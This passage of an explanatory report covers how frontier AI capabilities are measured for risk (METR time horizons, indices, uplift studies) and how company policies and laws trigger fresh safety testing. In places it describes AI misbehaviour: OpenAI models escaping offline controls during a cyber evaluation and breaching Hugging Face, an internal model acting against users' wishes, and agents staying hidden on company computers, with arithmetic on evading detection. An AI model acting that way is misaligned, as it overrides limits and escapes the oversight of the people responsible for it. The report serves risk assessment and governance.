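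Two of the unreleased models on METR's chart scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay suspected that the unreleased and public models were different versions of the same underlying models. The early and April versions of Mythos Preview differed much more in cyber ability, even though they shared a name.

### How much can one number predict?

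Despite these problems, a general index is still useful as a warning. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Ho and colleagues found that the Epoch index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons. Epoch AI also reported that both measures began rising faster in 2024.

A prediction that works well across several years of models may work poorly for a single release, however. Suppose the time horizons in a study have a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings, and the index accounts for 85% of their variance. The standard deviation of what remains is

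$$2.5 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.85} \approx 0.97$$

or nearly one doubling. A model's actual horizon could easily be half or twice what its index score suggests.

The index would be even worse at distinguishing models released around the same time. If their predicted horizons had a standard deviation of only half a doubling and the errors were as large as before, the index would account for only 21% of the variance in their horizons. It could still easily distinguish GPT-5 from GPT-3, but that helps little in deciding whether this month's model is more dangerous than last month's.

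Time horizons also mostly measure software work, which many of the benchmarks in the index cover too. The index could be a worse guide to abilities that few of its benchmarks test. Specialized training could make it less reliable still by improving one skill and leaving the rest almost unchanged. OpenAI, for example, has a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity.

A large rise in a general index is good evidence that many abilities have improved, probably including some dangerous ones. An index that includes a company's internal models, as AECI did, can also reveal a change in the pace of improvement. A flat index is much weaker evidence that nothing dangerous has changed, because a new cyber skill may barely affect an average over dozens of tests. Even a complete and accurate index couldn't show whether a model can finish an attack like Cooling Tower, or how much of a company's research is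 done by AI.

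## Which measures best track progress that matters for risk?

A test helps people judge risk only if dangerous and harmless models would score differently on it. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from astronomy to law, no longer meets this condition. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A model that can carry out a cyberattack alone may now get the same MMLU score as one that can't.

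### What a good risk measure needs

A good measure includes tasks that the best current models fail, because once a model passes the hardest tasks, the test shows only that its ability is at least that high. The tasks should also resemble the harmful activity. For example, letting a model attack a practice network gives better evidence of whether it could break into a company's network than asking it questions about security. Evaluators also have to work to elicit the model's full ability, because a poor harness or a small token budget can hide an ability that an attacker would bring out.

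Measurement error does less harm if evaluators know roughly how large it is. If a model's time horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, a company can prepare for 66. With only a single figure and no estimate of its error, the company wouldn't know how high a value to prepare for.

Results also have to arrive in time. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only ten weeks after Fable 5.1. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and its page on time horizons listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without one. Cost also limits evaluators. METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000, and some of those people would fail.

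Finally, developers shouldn't be able to raise the score much by training toward the test. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but it has published a short description of each task in HCAST. *How to game the METR plot* points out that few tasks fell in the range of around two to four hours, and many of those were hacking contests. A developer could therefore lengthen its model's time horizon by training on such contests. The model would gain a real skill, but a much narrower one than a longer time horizon suggests.

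These requirements conflict. A realistic task that takes a month leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it is slow and expensive to run. A quick, automatically graded test is cheap for evaluators to run, but its speed and automatic grading also make it easy for developers to train on.

### Time Horizon 1.1

For most of 2026, METR's public chart used Time Horizon 1.1, a version of its test. METR had expanded the original set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Adding more long tasks reduced the uncertainty. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

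However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than before, and estimated the other 26. In an error analysis, METR (2026) found that 80% of such estimates fall within about a factor of four of a task's true length. A task estimated at 16 hours could plausibly take between 4 and 64 hours.

Errors in estimating how long tasks take tend to inflate the measured horizons of the best models. Suppose that 20 tasks each take 8 hours, but researchers label ten of them as 4 hours and ten as 16. A model that can do 8-hour tasks will then seem able to do 16-hour ones. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to a 60% reduction.

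The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR left out the tasks whose solutions are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Five AI research tasks accounted for almost all of the drop. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign of memorization, so Opus 4.6 may just be unusually good at this kind of work. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate of the model's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

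Changing the set of tasks can change which release looks like the bigger advance. On the original tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was 1.5 times o3's, and Opus 4.5's was 2.1 times GPT-5's. On the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, those ratios were 1.8 and 1.5. By that measure GPT-5, which disappointed many people, looks like the bigger advance, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

Equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a model can double its horizon with little real improvement.

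### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and its task set contained nothing longer than 30 hours. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in an update published on November 20. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. A company that kept up with this trend and released a model every ten weeks would lengthen its models' horizon by more than half with each release.

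In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's new task set can measure stronger models, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates, so task lengths are still uncertain.

METR also added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On coding and optimization tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested.

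This contrast matters for forecasts of automated AI research because researchers must judge which experiments are worth running. Companies can't easily train this judgment with reinforcement learning, because success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm. An AI without it could still speed up research a lot if people chose the experiments and the AI did the rest.

The test-design task also shows how a flat result can hide progress. None of the designs was usable, but METR's staff also rated how close each model came. Faisal reports that they placed Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they had placed every model "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to say yet how fast models are improving at them.

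### How well does the time horizon stand up to criticism?

Witkin argues that METR's human times are too unreliable to support any conclusion. For the original study, METR recruited most of the people it timed for HCAST through its employees' professional contacts, and used about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, and only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so the others had a financial reason to take longer. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's confidence intervals don't account for these problems because they treat the human times as exact.

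A common reply is that inflated times wouldn't affect the trend. If experts needed only a fifth of the recorded time for every task, each horizon would be a fifth as long, but the doubling time would be the same. Witkin answers that the errors may not be uniform. If experts save a larger share of the recorded time on long tasks than on short ones, the true range of task lengths is narrower and the horizon has grown more slowly than METR's chart suggests.

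*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested part of this by including uncertainty about human times in the calculation. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

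Some errors make the models look worse than they are. METR times only the people who succeeded, which understates the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. Accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also change if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this. Witkin's evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust any particular horizon, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the trend.

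Witkin also estimated that nearly two-thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original set had some risk of contamination, including tasks whose questions were public but whose solutions were not. METR found public solutions for about 15% of the tasks in the later set. Excluding those tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, with Opus 4.6 as the main exception.

#### Does the trend apply to real work?

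METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than most work and rarely penalize a single mistake. But it says it found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

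For those longer estimates, Naam used horizons that were inferred from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. The inference adds error. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks that employees assign, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. If 20% were impossible, it would have to complete all the others.

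Naam also found that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than these extrapolations predicted. A constant share of impossible tasks can't easily explain this, because it would shorten the horizon but wouldn't by itself slow its growth. However, the finding covers only a few months. Naam's comparison is most relevant to predicting how soon AI could take over ordinary jobs. It is less relevant to an attacker whose goal is clear and easy to check, because such work has more in common with METR's tasks.

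### How reliable does a dangerous model have to be?

A horizon depends on the success rate that evaluators choose. Using the same curve as before, the horizon for a success rate *p* is

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 give a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Continuing the same curve would put the 99% horizon at around 20 seconds. That last figure shows only how unreliable the curve is at its ends, because other reasonable curves can double even the 80% horizon. To measure a 99% success rate to within half a percentage point, METR would need about 1,500 independent attempts at tasks of one length.

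METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. But someone judging a particular danger needs to know how long the horizons are as well as how fast they are growing.

High reliability matters most when one failure can expose or ruin a whole operation. Suppose a group of agents tries to keep running on a company's computers without anyone noticing. If they have a 5% chance each day of making a mistake that reveals them, they have a 21% chance of going unnoticed for 30 days. Reducing the daily risk to 1% raises that chance to 74%. Reliability also matters when people let an agent control something important without checking its work.

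For other dangers, a low success rate is enough to cause harm. If each attempt independently works 1% of the time, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. At 5%, 59 attempts are enough. If each attempt costs $50, a 1% success rate works out to an average of $5,000 per success, which a criminal group could easily afford. Attempts at the same target often succeed or fail together, so repeating them may help less than if they were independent. An attacker can avoid this by trying different targets.

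Many attackers can retry but also risk detection. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, leads to the attacker's detection with probability *d*, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of succeeding before being caught is

$$\frac{p}{p + d}$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of getting the attacker caught and stopped, the attacker eventually succeeds 83% of the time. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the attacker succeeds only 20% of the time. A 50% horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time, measures neither chance. For cyberattacks, it would be more useful for evaluators to report how often an agent succeeds at least once in many attempts, and how many of its failures a defender would have noticed.

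### Measuring uplift by comparing two models

An uplift study compares how people perform with and without AI help. METR's second trial with software developers ran into trouble because many refused to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that avoids this problem by giving everyone an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and asked them all to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Each person had eight hours of active working time.

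People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR describes as a 1.8-fold speedup. Developers in the earlier trial had held back the work that AI helps with most, but participants in this one couldn't because the task was fixed.

This design suits point releases because it measures how much more people can do with the new model than with the old one. If a later study used the same task and found a 1.3-fold speedup from a newer model over Fable 5, the combined gain over Opus 4.6 would be about 2.3-fold. Eventually, though, the program would run about as fast as the computer allows, and further improvements in the model would no longer show. The pilot also covers only one task, whose result a computer can check by timing the program. The speedup could be smaller in research that requires more judgment.

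### What developers' output can show

Usage data can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Epoch AI looked at the public code repository for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, from April 2025 to June 2026. It asked three AI models to estimate how long each accepted pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, took the median, and divided those hours among the days when the contributor had worked on it. The main analysis covers 41 core contributors.

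An engineer can't do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so output above that level suggests help from AI. Such days made up 2.0% of the total in the second quarter of 2025, but that was only two days out of 101. The share was 0.7% in the third quarter and 1.0% in the fourth, then rose to 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.2% in the second. The rise came just after late 2025, when many programmers said agents had suddenly become much more useful.

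The figures don't show that a particular model caused the change. Codex itself was improving, and a few very productive people could have had a large effect on the figures for a group of 41. The AI judges were also imprecise. For the typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

Epoch AI calls its estimates an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have built less or chosen simpler designs. Suppose an agent writes tests that would have taken an engineer 30 hours, but the engineer would have settled for a two-hour version. The estimate would count 30 hours, even though AI saved the engineer at most two. An agent that writes more code than necessary would also raise the estimate, because the judges estimated how long it would take to reproduce the exact change.

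### The main measures compared

| Measure | Detects early | Misses | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question sets | New knowledge, or a loss of ability after an update | Progress above the ceiling; long tasks | Fast and cheap |
| Capability indices | Broad jumps and changes in the pace of progress | A dangerous skill that few of the tests cover | Fast once scores exist |
| Long agent tasks | Ability to work without human help | Messy work, and anything beyond the longest task | Weeks; expensive |
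| Paid real-world projects | Work good enough for a client, in many fields | Near misses; harmful skills nobody sells | Slow, because people judge the work |
| Uplift studies | How much a model adds to what people can do | What AI can do alone; rare successes | Weeks or months; expensive |
| Usage data | Changes in how people work | Abilities nobody has used yet; causes | Continuous, but late |
| Previously unsolved problems | Ability beyond that of human experts | Reliability; unreported failures | Unpredictable |
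| Expert surveys | Changes that insiders notice before there is data | Shared mistakes and exaggeration | Fast and cheap |

A model can look much weaker on tests of real work than on a capability index or a time horizon. Opus 4.6 did on the Remote Labor Index, and so did the leading models in Hong's tests.

Unsolved problems are useful tests because they have no published answers to memorize, and for many mathematical problems a computer can check the proof. But it is often unclear how many attempts failed, so one solution could come from a model that solves half of such problems or one in ten thousand. This is a serious weakness when deciding whether to rely on the model, but not when one success is enough to cause harm. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software, for example, is an unsolved problem that an attacker needs to solve only once.

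Surveys are the weakest evidence of how large a change is. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. But programmers described a change in late 2025, months before it became clear in the Codex data. A sudden shift in what experienced users report is a good reason to start a more careful study.

### Which measures suit which risks?

For cyberattacks, long agent tasks are the best measure if evaluators use realistic networks, large budgets and many attempts. Finding previously unknown flaws comes next because it shows what a model can do against real software, although the results depend heavily on how much people spend on the search. An index of cyber tests alone is useful but ranks third. A general index comes last because a large change in one skill may barely affect it.

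Uplift studies with a company's newest internal models should get the most weight in judging whether AI is speeding up AI research. They test directly whether AI causes a speedup, and can detect one before faster research has produced better models. A capability index that includes unreleased models is next best. It measures the overall pace of progress but not the reason for it. Usage data from inside the company can show whether a speedup on test tasks extends to daily work. Staff surveys should get the least weight.

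Long agent tasks are also the most useful measure for the risk that agents will act against their developers' wishes, but the 80% horizon and how often agents' mistakes would expose them matter more for this risk. Tests of judgment are the next most useful, because such agents would have to plan without instructions. Usage data is a poor measure of this risk because it mostly records what agents do when people ask.

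The best evidence of whether a model could help an untrained person do something dangerous is an uplift study in which beginners attempt a harmless task that needs the same skills. A fixed question set is easier to run, but it is a second choice because a high score wouldn't show that a beginner could use the knowledge. A low score would still be somewhat reassuring.

Performance on paid projects is the best early measure of effects on jobs, and usage data is the best later check. Time horizons are less useful here because they mostly cover software tasks and leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult.

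Few of these results will be ready on the day a company releases a new version. The most practical measures at that point are a capability index and a small private set of hard agent tasks, which can help evaluators decide which slower studies to run first.

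## How do safety rules decide when a new model needs fresh testing?

Full safety tests can take weeks, and companies now often release new models only weeks or months apart. Safety policies and laws therefore contain reassessment triggers, which are conditions that require a company to evaluate a new or changed model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as a topic the policies have in common, though each company handles it differently.

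A rule that triggers fresh testing has to define what counts as a new model and which earlier model to compare it with. It should also settle whether testing is required in two less obvious cases, when an old model gets better tools and when only the company's own staff use a new model.

### How small steps can avoid a test

The choice of comparison matters most when releases are frequent. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a company keeps up with that pace and releases a model every month. Each model's horizon is then

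$$2^{1/3.6} \approx 1.21$$

times the previous one's, a gain of 21%. Suppose also that the company's policy requires a full assessment whenever the horizon has doubled. The policy could measure that doubling from the previous release or from the last model that had a full assessment.

| Release | Growth since previous release | Growth since last full assessment | Growth since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
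| 1 | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |
| 2 | 1.21 times | 1.47 times | 1.47 times |
| 3 | 1.21 times | 1.78 times | 1.78 times |
| 4 | 1.21 times | 2.16 times (test due) | 2.16 times |
| 8 | 1.21 times | 2.16 times (test due) | 4.7 times |
| 12 | 1.21 times | 2.16 times (test due) | 10 times |

If the company compares each model with the previous release, no model comes close to doubling the horizon, so the company never has to run a full assessment, even though the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Comparing each model with the last one fully assessed would instead require a full assessment at the fourth, eighth and twelfth releases.

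Under the first rule, a company that releases a model every four months has to test every one, while a company that makes equally fast progress through monthly releases doesn't have to test any. This can happen even if nobody is trying to avoid the tests.

Comparing a new model with the last full assessment is only as reliable as the measurements used. If evaluators underestimate the growth by a factor of 1.5, the true horizon has to triple before they see a doubling, which delays the test from the fourth release to the sixth. If they overestimate it by the same factor, the test comes at the second release. With a saturated benchmark, they may never see a doubling.

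A company can avoid this problem by testing on fixed dates, but then how much progress goes untested depends on how fast models are improving. At the recent pace, the horizon grows about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

### Anthropic's triggers

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) required a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. A model met this standard if, since that assessment, its effective compute had risen fourfold or six months of improvements had accumulated.

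Effective compute combines training compute with improvements in method. A fourfold rise means the new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with four times the training compute. The six-month threshold covered further training and better elicitation, including prompts and harnesses. Anthropic used calendar time for these because it had no good way to measure their effect.

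The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, set a three-month interval for testing. According to Anthropic's public log of policy changes (2026), one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. A longer interval can produce better tests, but it also leaves more time for capabilities to improve untested.

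The fourfold rule had the advantage of requiring tests sooner when progress sped up. In an example from the current policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. Fourfold growth then takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would require a test first. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the fourfold rule would require a test after less than four months.

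#### The current policy

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped both numbers. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's publicly deployed models. Between reports, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The policy doesn't define "significantly", so Anthropic decides which models qualify.

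The earlier public analyses can include system cards, which companies publish with new models to describe their tests. If each card analyzes these risks, the next model only has to be compared with the one just before it, as in the first rule in the example above. A year of 21% steps might then never require a separate analysis.

The Risk Reports limit the damage from an unnoticed jump in capability because they are due whether or not anyone spots one, and the system cards also contain test results. But a Risk Report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Its information could be seven months old by the time the next report appears, long enough for the time horizon to grow almost fourfold.

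A model can require an analysis even if it is only used internally. Anthropic must publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company could pose much greater risks than any it has publicly analyzed. This rule covers risks from automated AI research and from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. Because the requirement depends on risk, improving an internal model's harness could trigger it. The policy has no such requirement for publicly released models, so an improved harness for one of them might not be formally reviewed until the next Risk Report.

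Two of the policy's four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks, even though Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview three months earlier because of its hacking skill. Anthropic can analyze other dangers in its Risk Reports, and a model with a large advance in hacking might still count as significantly more capable. But the policy doesn't guarantee a fresh analysis for a model that has improved only at hacking.

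Outside review has a separate trigger. Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the capability requirement a very high bar. A model meets it only by crossing the threshold for automated research, which in practice means replacing all of Anthropic's researchers or doubling the pace of AI progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI is speeding up research a lot but other factors are slowing it down by as much, because progress might then continue at the same rate.

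### OpenAI's triggers

OpenAI said in 2023 that it didn't call its policy a "responsible scaling policy" because better algorithms can make a model dramatically more capable without much more computing power. A testing trigger based on scale could therefore miss the change.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't cover. It has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The examples it gives of covered deployments include:

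- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them
- significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as new features, if they make the earlier assessment out of date
- incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

The framework compares models with fixed thresholds rather than with one another, so a series of small updates should eventually require a new assessment. Better methods for drawing out a model's abilities can also require one. OpenAI treats any single measurement of those abilities as a lower bound, and says it will reassess its evaluations as these methods improve.

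The rule for incremental updates is weaker because it applies only after somebody notices a large increase in capability. If OpenAI looked only at SWE-bench Verified, an update like the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would seem to need no further testing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, decides unclear cases.

#### What changed in 2026

An incident in July showed why internal models need their own triggers for testing. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model responsible was a research model that OpenAI hadn't planned to release, so a rule that covered only public releases would not have applied to it.

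The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described another internal model, trained to work on long tasks. Limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The model's persistence helped it with long mathematical work but also gave it more chances to do things users didn't want, as Tarre explains in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026). OpenAI used the failures to design new tests before it let staff use the model again. So use can show that a model needs retesting even if it hasn't changed.

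In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to produce safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This trigger would be unusually early because it applies before the model is finished, but OpenAI presented it as an initial guideline.

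OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report on the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI reviews a model before staff start using it in their daily work, because it will then have access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. The review tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and whether monitoring systems can track what it does. The need for a review depends on this access, not on how much better the model is than the last one, so a model with the same benchmark score as its predecessor would still need one.

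Stage reviews work less well for changes within a stage. OpenAI's researchers sometimes run models on a much larger scale than customers do, and once combined 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem. Using 10,000 agents instead of one could greatly increase what a model can do without moving it to a new stage. OpenAI relies on isolation and constant monitoring to limit the danger of these larger runs.

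### Google DeepMind's triggers

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, resembled Anthropic's old rule. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model).

A revision in February 2025 replaced these numbers with a plan to regularly test the most powerful models and any model that showed an exceptional increase in capability. The tests have an "alert threshold", set low enough that a model below it should not become dangerous before the next round of tests. The faster models improve, the lower the threshold has to be. With tests every six months and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, it would have to be less than a third of the dangerous level.

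The revision, like Anthropic's current policy, leaves the company to judge what is exceptional. In September 2025, Google DeepMind also extended some of its safety reviews to models it uses internally on a large scale.

### What the law requires

#### European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Companies can show that they comply by following the Act's voluntary *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code sends regulators a report on each such model, explaining why its risks are acceptable.

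The company has to update the report if a change seriously undermines that explanation. The code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing time per answer, so a better harness can require an updated report even if the model stays the same. OpenAI has committed to reconsidering the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

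The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a company builds from one large initial training run as the same model, so several point releases could legally be a single model. Each release may still need reassessment, because the duty to update the report depends on what has changed, not on what the company calls the release.

The code allows less testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already had a full assessment. One condition is that the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. If those benchmarks are saturated, a more dangerous model could meet this condition. The company must also have no other reason to expect greater risk, so evidence of such risk from harder tests would rule out the exemption. But a company that relied on the lightweight benchmarks might not have that evidence.

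#### United States

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report before deploying a new model, and large developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

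The law also requires a report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. It sets no numerical threshold. Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A company can therefore choose a rule that compares each version only with the one before. The law penalizes large developers that break their own frameworks and requires them to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

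OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the California and EU rules. It applies only to models above the legal computing thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework has no computing threshold.

No federal statute sets a general trigger for retesting AI models.

#### The triggers side by side

| Rule | What it compares a model with | Can better tools trigger a reassessment? | Can internal use? |
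|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | The last model fully assessed | Yes, through the six-month clock | Yes |
| Anthropic, current policy | All models it has analyzed in public | For public models, only through the regular Risk Reports | Yes, if the risk is much greater |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Danger thresholds and existing safeguards | Yes, if the change is significant | Yes, for agents that substantially extend what AI can do |
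| Google DeepMind, 2025 versions | Danger thresholds and previous models | Mainly through regular testing | Yes, for some large-scale uses |
| EU Code of Practice | The case for accepting the model's risks | Yes | Mainly for models headed for the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework specifies | Depends on that framework | Regular summaries, but no set trigger |

### What happens when a model passes a rule-out test?

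After a trigger starts an assessment, the company still has to reach a conclusion about the model. Companies have often relied on rule-out tests, arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability if it scores below a set level. For example, a model that can't fix a simple bug can't replace a software engineer, but one that can fix it may still be unable to do the whole job.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Every model with the ability would pass their test, and so would 95% of similar models without it. If the new model passes, the probability rises only to about 10.5%. The pass is very weak evidence of danger, but the evaluators have lost their reason for thinking the model is safe, so they now need a harder test or a different kind of evidence.

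Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. To rule this out, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. By February 2026, this argument no longer worked. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's own automated tests for the threshold.

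#### The survey of 16 researchers

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 relied mainly on a survey of 16 of the company's researchers. None thought the model could do an entry-level researcher's job, and Anthropic concluded that it hadn't crossed the threshold.

Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised, when it released Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10.

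There is a reasonable case for asking researchers, who know what the job involves, including the parts that automated tests leave out, such as deciding which experiment to run next. They had also seen how the model handled real work at the company. A model could do very well on self-contained programming tasks and still be little help on real projects, and people who use it every day would probably notice.

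But the survey is weak evidence for such an important decision. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, up to about 17% of all the company's researchers could disagree with their unanimous "no". The main problem is that they could all be wrong in the same way, which asking more of them wouldn't solve. They work at the same company, use the same tools and may not have discovered what the model could do in a better harness. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged even how AI affected their own speed, and METR has criticized Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey.

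Anthropic's employees also have an interest in the answer, since a "yes" could mean more work before a release. They may have answered honestly, but outsiders can't check their answers the way they could check a benchmark score by rerunning the test.

The survey also fits poorly with the policy in force at the time, which called for empirical tests that gave "strong evidence" that a model lacked the necessary skills. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. A critic could fairly argue that saturated tests and 16 opinions didn't meet that standard.

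Treating the threshold as crossed might not have changed much in practice. It would have required security measures that Anthropic already had, plus a written explanation of how the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models. The sabotage report covered much of the same material. The bigger problem was that the rule became weaker, because its threshold now depended on a judgment by the company it was supposed to constrain.

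#### Who has to prove what?

When a model passes the automated tests in OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group can treat the capability threshold as crossed or ask for a "deep dive", such as a study by outside experts. OpenAI first said that its model Astra might reach the highest cybersecurity threshold, then ran more evaluations. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached it and needed stronger safeguards. The group can still decide that a model is below a threshold despite its test results, so OpenAI's framework too depends on the company's judgment.

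Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy two weeks after publishing the sabotage report. Under the old policy, a model counted as having crossed a threshold unless Anthropic could show otherwise, so unclear evidence required more caution. The new policy removes that requirement for automated research, where a model crosses the threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has. But Anthropic now has to publish its view of the overall risk every three to six months, whether or not any model has crossed a threshold.

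## How can a warning system avoid false reassurance?

False reassurance means concluding that risk hasn't risen from a test that would have given the same result if it had. A test that finds nothing alarming is reassuring only if it would probably have flagged a dangerous model, so a company can estimate how often its tests would miss one.

### The chance of danger when no alarm sounds

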